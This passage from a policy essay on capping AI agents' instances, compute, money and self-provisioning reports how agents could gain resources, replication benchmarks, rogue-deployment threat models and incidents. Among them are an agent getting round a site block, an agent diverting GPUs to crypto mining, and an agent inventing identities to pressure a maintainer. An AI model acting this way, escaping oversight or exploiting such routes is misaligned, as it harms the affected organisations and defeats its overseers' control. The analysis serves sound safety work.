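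Large holdings therefore help most to deter ordinary wrongs such as fraud and negligence, where a court can take more than the agent hoped to gain. No fine could outweigh the gain from taking control from people altogether, and an agent could use its holdings to pay for the attempt. A revocable allowance with a low cap on holdings deters ordinary wrongs somewhat less, but leaves the agent less money to fund a takeover. This tradeoff seems good as long as nobody can tell which systems would attempt one.

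### Laws against AI ownership

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system produced or earned would belong to the people or organizations responsible for it. The bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from serving as a company's director or manager. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

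The ban on ownership might still allow an A-corp, because the company would own the property and people would own the company, but the ban on AI managers would rule it out. As early as 2018, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because he thought such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. He also feared that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that a government can require registration from anyone who wants access to American customers or computing power, though it could enforce a ban in the same way.

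A ban on ownership would still let an agent move any amount of someone else's money, so it isn't the same as a holding cap of zero. An agent with the password to its owner's account could spend $1 million without owning any of it, and Knight's software also traded without owning anything.

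## Whether an agent may obtain its own cloud resources

An agent can get more computing power than its developer gave it without having any money. It might open a free account, use a server someone forgot to switch off, or break into one. Caps on the instances, computation and money people give a system therefore limit what it has only if it can't get more on its own.

### Granted, bought, earned and taken

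The amount of any resource that a system holds is

resources held = granted + bought + earned + taken

The granted part is what a person deliberately assigned to the system. The bought part is what the system paid for from a budget a person gave it. The earned part is what it received for its work, including anything it bought with its own income. The taken part is what it uses without the owner's permission.

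Suppose a developer gives an agent ten servers and sets a cap of ten. The agent rents four more with its expense budget, does some work for another company in exchange for the use of three, and runs programs on five that belong to a stranger. It now has 22 servers, but the developer's scheduler still counts ten.

| Part | Example | Main safeguard | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | Ten servers in the developer's account | Quota or scheduler | Developer |
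| Bought | Four rented servers | Spending limit, approval of new accounts | Card issuer, cloud provider |
| Earned | Three servers in return for work | Cap on holdings, approval of outside work | Bank, developer |
| Taken | Five servers that belong to a stranger | Isolation, security and monitoring | Developer, owner of the servers |

An agent can buy or earn a server only if someone agrees to the deal, and that person can refuse. Theft doesn't require anyone's agreement, so preventing it depends on how well the developer contains the agent and how well the owner protects the server. Lowering the cap in the example from ten servers to five would still leave the agent with 17, and might give it more reason to look for others.

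The bought and earned parts can also feed each other. If each rented accelerator costs *c* a month and earns *r*, and the agent spends all its income on renting more, the number of accelerators after *t* months is

N(t) = N(0) × (r/c)^t

If *r/c* is 1.1, ten accelerators become a thousand in about four years, and if it is 2, in less than seven months. If it is below 1, the number shrinks. Issue 467 of Jack Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, cites an estimate by Patel that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, or 15 times the current price. With a ratio of 15, one accelerator would become more than 3,000 in three months.

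No agent could find customers that fast, and Patel argues that rents would rise toward what the chips can earn, which would push *r/c* back toward 1. An agent in hiding would probably earn less per chip than its legal competitors, so they might outbid it. But high rents would not slow an agent that steals its computing power.

### What it takes to rent a server

Renting a server normally takes four things, and somebody can refuse each of them:

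1. **Identity.** The customer opens an account with an email address and often a phone number or company documents. The provider can turn the customer away or ask for more evidence.
2. **Payment.** The customer supplies a card or another way to pay, which the bank can decline. Free trials sometimes skip this step.
3. **Quota.** The provider limits how much each account can use. Amazon's cloud service, for example, has set the default for its main line of accelerator servers at zero, so a new customer has to ask for an increase.
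4. **Credentials.** Software needs a digital key to start a server. The account's owner decides what each key allows and when it expires.

An agent that works inside its owner's account can skip the first two steps, because the owner has already completed them. The resources it can add then depend largely on its key's permissions. Permission to start servers is fairly safe if the quota is low. Permission to request a higher quota is riskier, and permission to issue new keys is riskier still, because an agent that can issue keys may be able to give itself the other permissions.

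Keys that expire help, but only partly. Suppose the payment agent's key lasts an hour, and the company renews it only while the task is open. Once the key expires, a copy of the agent left on a server can't start another server. But the server it is on keeps running until somebody stops it, so that server needs an expiry date too.

### Growing within an account and opening a new one

On the day of a big sale, an agent that manages an online shop might raise the number of servers from 5 to 20 and lower it again at night. Cloud customers have automated this kind of scaling for years. All 20 servers appear on the same bill and in the same log, and one administrator can stop them all. If a person approved the ceiling of 20 in advance, the agent has obtained only what it was allowed.

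A new cloud account usually comes with its own quota, so an agent can get around a limit on servers or on instances by spreading work over many accounts. The company's administrators may not know that the new accounts exist, in which case they can't stop the servers in them.

Many companies use several accounts for good reasons, such as keeping tests away from live systems. They can create these accounts inside one organization, with a shared bill and an administrator who has authority over all of them. An agent could then open accounts without escaping control, as long as a limit also covers the organization's total.

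### Services that sign agents up

Cloud companies have begun to make it easier for agents to open accounts. In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, announced a system it designed with the payments company Stripe. The user signs in to Stripe and tells a coding agent what to build. The agent picks the services it needs from a catalog. Stripe vouches for the user's identity and gives Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. The agent can then buy a web address and put the finished application online.

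A person has to accept Cloudflare's terms and, if Stripe has no payment method on file, add one. If the user already has a Cloudflare account, they must also give the agent access to it. Otherwise, Cloudflare automatically opens an account and returns a key that the agent can use. The extra approval sensibly protects whatever is in an existing account, but a cap on resources needs the stricter check on new accounts, because they add to what the agent has.

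By default, Stripe limits spending to $100 a month at each provider, enough to rent the $3-an-hour accelerator from the earlier example for about 33 hours. But the user can raise the limit, and each new provider adds another $100, just as each new payee adds to the total under Dakota's separate budgets.

Cloudflare also invites any platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's role. Stripe sets the $100 limit, so another platform might choose a different one. Cloudflare would rely on that platform to identify its users, and a platform that lets people sign up with only an email address has very little information about them.

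### Tests of self-replication

Cloudflare's system gives agents a legitimate route to cloud resources, set up by a person. UK AISI has tested how well models can obtain computing power without such a route. Its benchmark RepliBench covers the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet: obtaining its own weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run on it, and keeping that copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks required for access to financial services. When UK AISI introduced the benchmark in April 2025, it reported that models could rent servers but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted.

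UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives results over time for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A model with a 60% success rate on separate tasks would succeed at replication less often, because it would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, each with a 60% chance of success, it would complete all four 13% of the time. But if it could make ten independent attempts unnoticed, its chance of at least one success would be about 75%. How dangerous these abilities are therefore depends a great deal on whether someone detects the failures.

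The tasks are also simpler than actual self-replication. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. AISI considered real-world success unlikely for the models it had tested and had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

The strongest models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at running a copy and keeping it going. So when a cloud provider checks a new customer, it is trying to stop agents at a stage they already handle fairly well. Their difficulty with the later stages gives some unplanned protection for now, but this will weaken as models improve.

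### From replication in the wild to rogue deployments

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024, reproduced by Longterm Wiki) describes agents that escape human control, earn money, buy AI chips and use them to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. It estimated that capturing 5% of the market for one common kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

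METR also doubted that basic identity checks would stop these agents from getting hardware. The agents could buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power available for inference. Even so, METR chose not to set a dedicated threshold for replication and prioritized testing more general abilities to act autonomously. METR was arguing about what might be possible, and no agent of the time came close to doing everything it described.

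METR has since looked more closely at agents inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

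An agent inside an AI company doesn't need to rent anything, because the accelerators and the model's weights are already there. Its rogue deployment would count toward the "taken" part of the sum. No bank or cloud provider would have a chance to block it, so the company would have to detect it from its own records of what runs on its hardware.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored those models. This makes METR's assessment much better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. But METR let each company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusions.

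A few months later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took computing resources outside their developer's control, though not mainly to start more copies of themselves.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An earlier incident involved hardware that an agent already had. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how teams affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an experimental agent for coding and similar work. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) drew attention to an episode in which ROME diverted accelerators from its own training to mining cryptocurrency, which means doing computations that a digital currency rewards with new coins. ROME also opened a covert connection to an outside server. Nobody had instructed it to do either.

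The researchers first thought the activity was an ordinary security breach. They traced it to ROME by comparing the times of the security alerts with records of the agent's actions. They described the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that lead to a reward.

The ROME incident is good evidence that an agent can use its hardware in a way nobody intended. It is not evidence that an agent can obtain its own resources, because ROME used accelerators its developers had already assigned to the training. No published account shows that ROME received any money or meant to buy anything. The report of the incident also comes only from the developers, whereas outside investigators examined the Hugging Face attack.

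If the mining had made money, the agent would have turned the computing power it was given into income. A spending limit wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent didn't have to buy anything. A quota would have limited how much it could mine, but not what it used the computing power for, so stopping the mining altogether required someone to notice what the accelerators were doing.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

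Cloud providers could check who their customers are, as banks do under the "know your customer" rules that Arbel and colleagues compare with thin identity. A provider that knows who is behind an account can contact that person, refuse anyone it has banned, and total a customer's use across several accounts. If it allowed each person three accounts, an agent that wanted a hundred would need 34 people.

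In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in 2021, and the reporting requirement was based on one President Biden signed in 2023.

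Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, and none appears to have followed. The revocation did not cover the 2021 order, so the basis for the identity checks remained in place. How carefully American providers check their customers depends largely on their own policies, along with sanctions and export controls.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it would not have covered an agent working for an American company, because it was aimed at foreign hackers. Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't show whether a person or an agent is operating the account. A customer may pass every check honestly and then give an agent a key with far too many permissions. To limit agents, a provider would also need to ask whether software can open accounts or raise quotas on the customer's behalf, and set lower limits if it can.

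Checks at the point of rental work best for very large models. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory. If a model's weights took up 5,000 gigabytes, an agent would need at least eight such servers to hold one copy. Few customers rent that much, so a provider could look closely at those who do. This scrutiny misses smaller models because they can run on a single accelerator or on a gaming computer at home.

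Identity checks don't stop an agent from taking over other people's hardware. Clark describes a prototype, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions, that spread between computers in a test and ran an openly available model on the accelerators it had taken over. It used no account that a provider could close. The researchers had given the prototype special tools, so it doesn't show that an ordinary agent would do this unprompted. But it does show that an agent could keep running without ever having been a customer of a cloud provider or a model company.

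Identity checks don't cover privately owned hardware either, unless governments register accelerator sales or chips need permission to run, as Aguirre proposes. A strict rule in one country could also send customers to providers in another. The checks mainly make it harder for an agent to increase the computing power it buys or earns without being noticed. That is still useful, because an agent that has to steal computing power must avoid detection for as long as it uses that power.

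### Letting agents provision within limits

The simplest rule would forbid agents from obtaining any resources, but it would rule out a lot of ordinary work. Cloudflare points out that a coding agent can't put an application online without an account, a way to pay and a key. An agent that tests a new payment system needs a separate server so that a mistake doesn't charge real customers. If a data center fails at night, an agent that can start replacement servers elsewhere may restore a website within minutes, while one that needs approval has to wait for somebody to wake up.

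Asking a person to approve every server could also make approval useless as a check. If an agent started 60 test servers a day and asked each time, its owner would probably soon approve the requests without reading them, including any that should be refused.

It makes more sense to let the agent start and stop servers freely within an approved account, and to require a person's consent only for steps that raise its limits: opening an account outside the organization, raising a quota, issuing a long-lasting key, and renting accelerators. Most websites and business software run on ordinary servers, so requiring consent for accelerators would rarely get in the way. The company could also approve emergency capacity in advance, such as ten extra servers in a second data center that shut down after 24 hours.

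Ordinary servers are too slow to run a large model at a useful speed, but they can hold an agent's notes and tools and send requests to a model that runs elsewhere. An agent with one cheap server and an API key from a model provider could start many instances without renting any accelerators. The company therefore also has to control which model providers its servers can reach and whose keys they use, and count those instances toward the same cap.

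## Harm that few instances can do, and where to set a limit

All four caps rest on the idea that a system becomes more dangerous as it gets more resources. But a cap on instances can't go below one, and one instance with the right access may be able to do serious harm.

### What single agents have done

In June 2026, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about health data and government spending in Australia. One agent requested information from a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The site blocked the request, so the agent got around the restriction and opened files that weren't public. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the site held aggregated statistics, not individual patients' records. OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patient records, according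 to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Neither account mentions a purchase, a rented server or help from other agents.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations during hacking exercises. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the agents were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. In one case, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious software package. It ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Those systems supplied their own computing power, so the number of machines affected didn't depend on how many instances Anthropic was running. One instance would have reached thousands of machines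 if thousands of people had installed the package.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incidents from 2025 and 2026. Fourteen involved a single agent, seven involved several, and the number in the Medicare case is unknown. A cap of 100 instances would have left each of the 14 single agents able to do what it did, but it might have made some of these incidents less likely, because they were rare events among many runs. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases after reviewing 141,006 runs that might have had internet access.

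### Strength and exposure

Running more instances increases their strength, meaning what they can do by combining their work. If a break-in takes a thousand agents, a cap of 100 may prevent it or at least slow it down. Running more instances also increases exposure, meaning the number of chances for something to go wrong, even if the instances never interact.

Suppose each instance does one task and has a chance *p* of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure among *N* instances is

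1 − (1 − p)^N

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 instances, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000.

The chance of a failure depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of instances running at once. If 100 instances work through a queue of 10,000 tasks, the probability of at least one failure is still 63%. The cap only spreads the failures over time, which helps if people notice the first one and stop the rest.

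A developer can reduce exposure and lose less work by limiting how many instances have dangerous access instead of how many run. Suppose 10,000 instances are running, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and a failure does serious harm only if the instance can reach the internet. Giving only 50 of them internet access cuts the probability of a harmful failure from 63% to 0.5%, and the other 9,950 can keep working. The limit doesn't help if the 50 pass on requests from the rest without checking them.

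### What AISI's 122 runs can show

To calculate exposure, a developer needs *p*, but few incident reports include it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of agent failures, doesn't calculate failure rates because public disclosures don't include how many runs went well.

UK AISI did publish this number for an incident in its own tests. In late July 2026, it ran two hacking exercises 122 times in total, using seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence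 of real-world harm. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that shows this agent's activity lasting 34.5 hours.

The 19 actions came from 10 of the 122 runs, or 8%. Dividing actions by runs would give 16%, which isn't a failure rate because most of the actions came from one agent pursuing one plan. The 8% figure also averages over large differences between models. A single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the actions, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

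| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The five other models averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would have a 13% chance of completing nine without an incident, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence that any of them is safe.

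These figures are good evidence that such behavior was common for Mythos 5 under AISI's conditions, but they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no filters. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), which describes a later simulated test by AISI, says the developer's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behavior it found. In some of the July runs, AISI also mistakenly led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

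The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

The rate can vary widely. In Anthropic's review it was about one in 47,000, if each of the three cases was a single run, compared with roughly one in five for Mythos 5 at AISI. The two figures don't conflict, because the reviews covered different models, tasks and kinds of misconduct. But a developer who applied *p* from one setting to the other could be off by a factor of thousands.

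### Why copies don't fail independently

Even with the right *p*, the 63% figure holds only if failures are independent, but instances with the same weights share the same flaws. Bouke points out that a shared environment or a task that is hard for every instance can also make failures correlated. The probability that at least one of 10,000 instances fails could then be anywhere from 0.01%, if they all fail together, to 100%.

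AISI's follow-up study gives direct evidence that copies fail together. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the record of the July attack, at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the agent's working summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. With all 16 edits, it kept attacking in every sample they observed, even though it usually answered correctly when asked whether the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

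Copies of Mythos 5 in the same situation mostly did the same thing, and one clear instruction changed what most of them did. Whether an instance failed depended far more on its weights and situation than on chance. If ten thousand copies worked on the same task, nearly all might therefore fail or nearly all might succeed. Their failures might be close to independent if they worked on unrelated tasks, because few of them would face the same cause of failure.

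Järviniemi and colleagues also compared eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. If runs were independent, it would take about 300 runs of Mythos 5.1 to match the risk of a single run of Mythos 5. On these figures, a developer could reduce the risk much more by changing models than by adopting any cap it would be likely to accept. However, the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

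### The incidents against the four caps

The table below gives judgments of what each cap would have done in the incidents described so far. It also covers a September report by Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. The judgments assume a limit of 100 connected instances, a modest token budget for each run, a spending limit of $100 a day, and a rule that agents can't obtain accounts, keys or servers without a person's approval.

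| Incident | Instances | Inference compute | Money | Self-provisioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare files | Unchanged: one agent was apparently enough | Probably unchanged: opening files takes little computation | Unchanged: no known purchase | Perhaps prevented, if the agent used access that a person would have refused |
| Malicious package on 15 systems | Unchanged: one agent | Probably unchanged: the package ran on other people's machines | Unchanged: publishing is normally free | Probably prevented: publishing normally requires an account |
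| AISI's hacking exercises | Slightly reduced: one agent did most of it | Reduced: the worst case lasted more than a day | Unchanged: the accounts were free | Mostly prevented: the plan relied on new accounts |
| Hugging Face attack | Reduced: fewer agents could have joined at once | Reduced: long runs gave agents time to organize | Unchanged: the agents took servers without paying | Prevented only if the barriers had held |
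| German wiki | Reduced: fewer agents to post and reply | Perhaps reduced: shorter runs leave less time to post | Unchanged: no known purchase | Probably unchanged: posting adds no servers or keys |
| ROME's cryptocurrency mining | Probably unchanged: no sign of a group | Reduced: a quota limits mining | Unchanged: no known purchase | Unchanged: it used hardware it already had |
| Probing of Epoch AI's website | Probably unchanged: a few agents are enough | Probably unchanged: probing takes little computation | Unchanged: no known purchase | Unclear: depends on how the agents posed as staff |
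| Knight Capital, 2012 (not an AI agent) | Unchanged: one faulty server | Unchanged: orders take little computation | Prevented: a working limit would have blocked the orders | Unchanged: it used the firm's own accounts |

A money cap would have made no difference in any of the AI cases, because the agents used resources that were free, already theirs or stolen. The rule against self-provisioning works best, but only if something enforces it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already broken through barriers that should have kept them off the internet.

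A chart in OpenAI's technical report offers some further evidence for compute caps. By Bouke's reading of it, almost no agents used the message board at the three lowest of seven reasoning-effort settings, and about 7% did at the highest. A limit on reasoning might have kept many agents off the board, though it would also have made them worse at their exercises.

Closing open internet connections would have helped most often, though the table doesn't include this measure. An open connection was among the causes in 19 of the 22 incidents. Bouke treats the chance that an agent oversteps its limits as the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. Closing the connection reduces the chance of success for every instance, however many there are.

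This is a serious problem for anyone who wants caps to be the main safeguard against today's failures, but a much weaker argument against using them to prevent a takeover. None of these agents needed a large workforce, because each was trying to finish a task, pass a test or mine cryptocurrency. No attempt on record depended on a million instances, so we can't tell from the record whether a cap would stop one that did.

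### Choosing a number

The easiest limit to calculate is one based on how many agents people can review. By the earlier estimates, one person can supervise about ten agents directly, or roughly 900 if automated monitors pass on only suspicious actions. A limit set this way ensures that someone looks at the work, but 900 agents aren't necessarily safe, since the Medicare agent caused harm with a single action that nobody stopped.

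A developer could instead base the limit on a demonstrated safety margin. If a model gets through *n* independent test runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To keep the chance of any failure at 1% when *N* instances do one task each, the rate has to be below 0.01/*N*. Putting these together gives

n = 300 × N

so each instance under the cap requires 300 clean test runs. A hundred instances require 30,000 runs, and 10,000 instances require 3 million. Even if all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review had been clean, they would have supported a limit of only 470.

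Supervised use could provide some of the evidence. A hundred instances that each finish ten tasks a day complete 30,000 in a month. But a failure can go undiscovered for more than a month. According to Bouke, the Medicare agent opened the files on June 18 and OpenAI discovered this on August 11, 54 days later. A developer that raised its limit after each month with no known failure would have raised it after both June and July.

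Tests that find no problems are also less convincing if the model recognizes that it is being tested. And tests of single instances don't establish that a group is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can if they share a folder. Franco and Gershenson's proofs concern guarantees that cover every possible case, so the proofs don't rule out useful statistical evidence. But that evidence has to come from tests of groups as large and as connected as the cap would allow.

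The same approach can limit how long one agent keeps trying. In Bouke's model, each attempt has a chance *e* of an out-of-scope action that succeeds, and a chance *h* of ending the run in any way, including success, a voluntary stop or an out-of-scope action. If the developer will accept a total risk of *ε*, the largest number of attempts is

K = ln(1 − εh/e) ÷ ln(1 − h), rounded down

Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success, a 0.9% chance that the agent stops and a 0.1% chance of an out-of-scope action, so *h*, their sum, is 5%. To keep the total risk of an out-of-scope action within 1%, the limit is 13 attempts. Without a limit, the risk would reach only 2%, because most runs would end in success. If the task is impossible, the limit falls to 10 attempts, and the risk without a limit rises to 10%.

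These numbers assume that the chances are the same on every attempt, which may not hold if the agent knows its budget. Still, the example supports a total cap when nobody is sure that a task has a solution. In one Anthropic test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task but couldn't because of a misconfiguration, and it tried to give up seven more times. A total cap would have ended the run.

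Developers would also need different limits for different work. Boddy and Joseph suggest this for their limits on agency, proposing stricter limits in sensitive fields and tests under hostile conditions, similar to banks' stress tests. They also propose that insurers charge more for riskier systems. Insurers could likewise charge more for higher instance counts, so that developers pay for some of the added risk. Insurance suits ordinary accidents better than a takeover, because nobody could collect after a takeover.

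Another option is to limit each connected group of instances to a share of all AI labor, such as 1%. Epoch AI's estimate of 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents on the chips shipped through 2027 would put that limit between 330,000 and 1.7 million instances. This keeps any one group small compared with the rest, which helps if the rest would resist it. But the limit grows with the total, and it fails if the groups cooperate, as Karnofsky feared.

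Each method guards against a different danger, so a cautious developer would calculate all three numbers and use the lowest. For now, the lowest will usually be the one based on review or testing, because 1% of the world's AI labor is far more than anyone can check.

### What current law counts

Laws that single out powerful AI models mostly identify them by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 1047 also used a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed the bill. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, supports such thresholds because a company can estimate training compute in advance and others can verify it afterward. It recommends using them to trigger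 closer scrutiny, since training compute doesn't track every risk.

Some laws also set thresholds based on revenue or number of users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its strictest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the AI Act, regulators can consider a model's reach, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

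None of these laws has a threshold for the number of running instances. A company that has reported a model can go from a thousand copies to ten million without crossing another threshold, although the computation used to run a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. User numbers are a poor substitute for instance counts, because one business customer might run a single agent or 5,000, and a company that keeps its best model for its own research has no outside users.

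A few provisions come closer. Biden's order also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same figure as Aguirre's proposed cap, but only if the clusters were for training AI. The AI Act lets regulators take into account a model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A government could build on this by having companies report the size of their largest connected group of agents, which would provide the numbers needed to set a sensible cap later.

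### Lost output and pressure to raise the limit

A cap greatly reduces output when instances do unrelated work. Cutting 10,000 customer-service agents to 100 would lose 99% of their output. At the $22.50 an hour that Anthropic's research agents cost, the other 9,900 would have used about $5.3 million of compute a day, and customers would presumably have valued their work at more than that. A cap could also prevent work that makes people safer, such as finding security flaws before attackers do.

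The company pays these costs immediately, while much of the benefit goes to other people, who are spared accidents. A company that keeps its limit while competitors raise theirs may lose customers without making the world much safer. A rule that applies to every company would remove much of the pressure to raise limits, although companies would still lobby for a higher limit.

Limits can also become outdated without commercial pressure. AISI has no customers to lose, yet it acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. The risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models.

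A promise to raise the limit after a period without incidents would give companies a reason not to disclose incidents. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. On September 10, a month after discovering what had happened, it told the Australian government about the Medicare files by writing to a general inbox.

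It would be safer to make every increase temporary. For example, a company might get permission to run 1,000 connected agents for six months, after which the limit would return to 100 unless new tests of the current model justified the higher number. The permission would also end if the company replaced the model or gave the agents new access, since the earlier tests would no longer apply.
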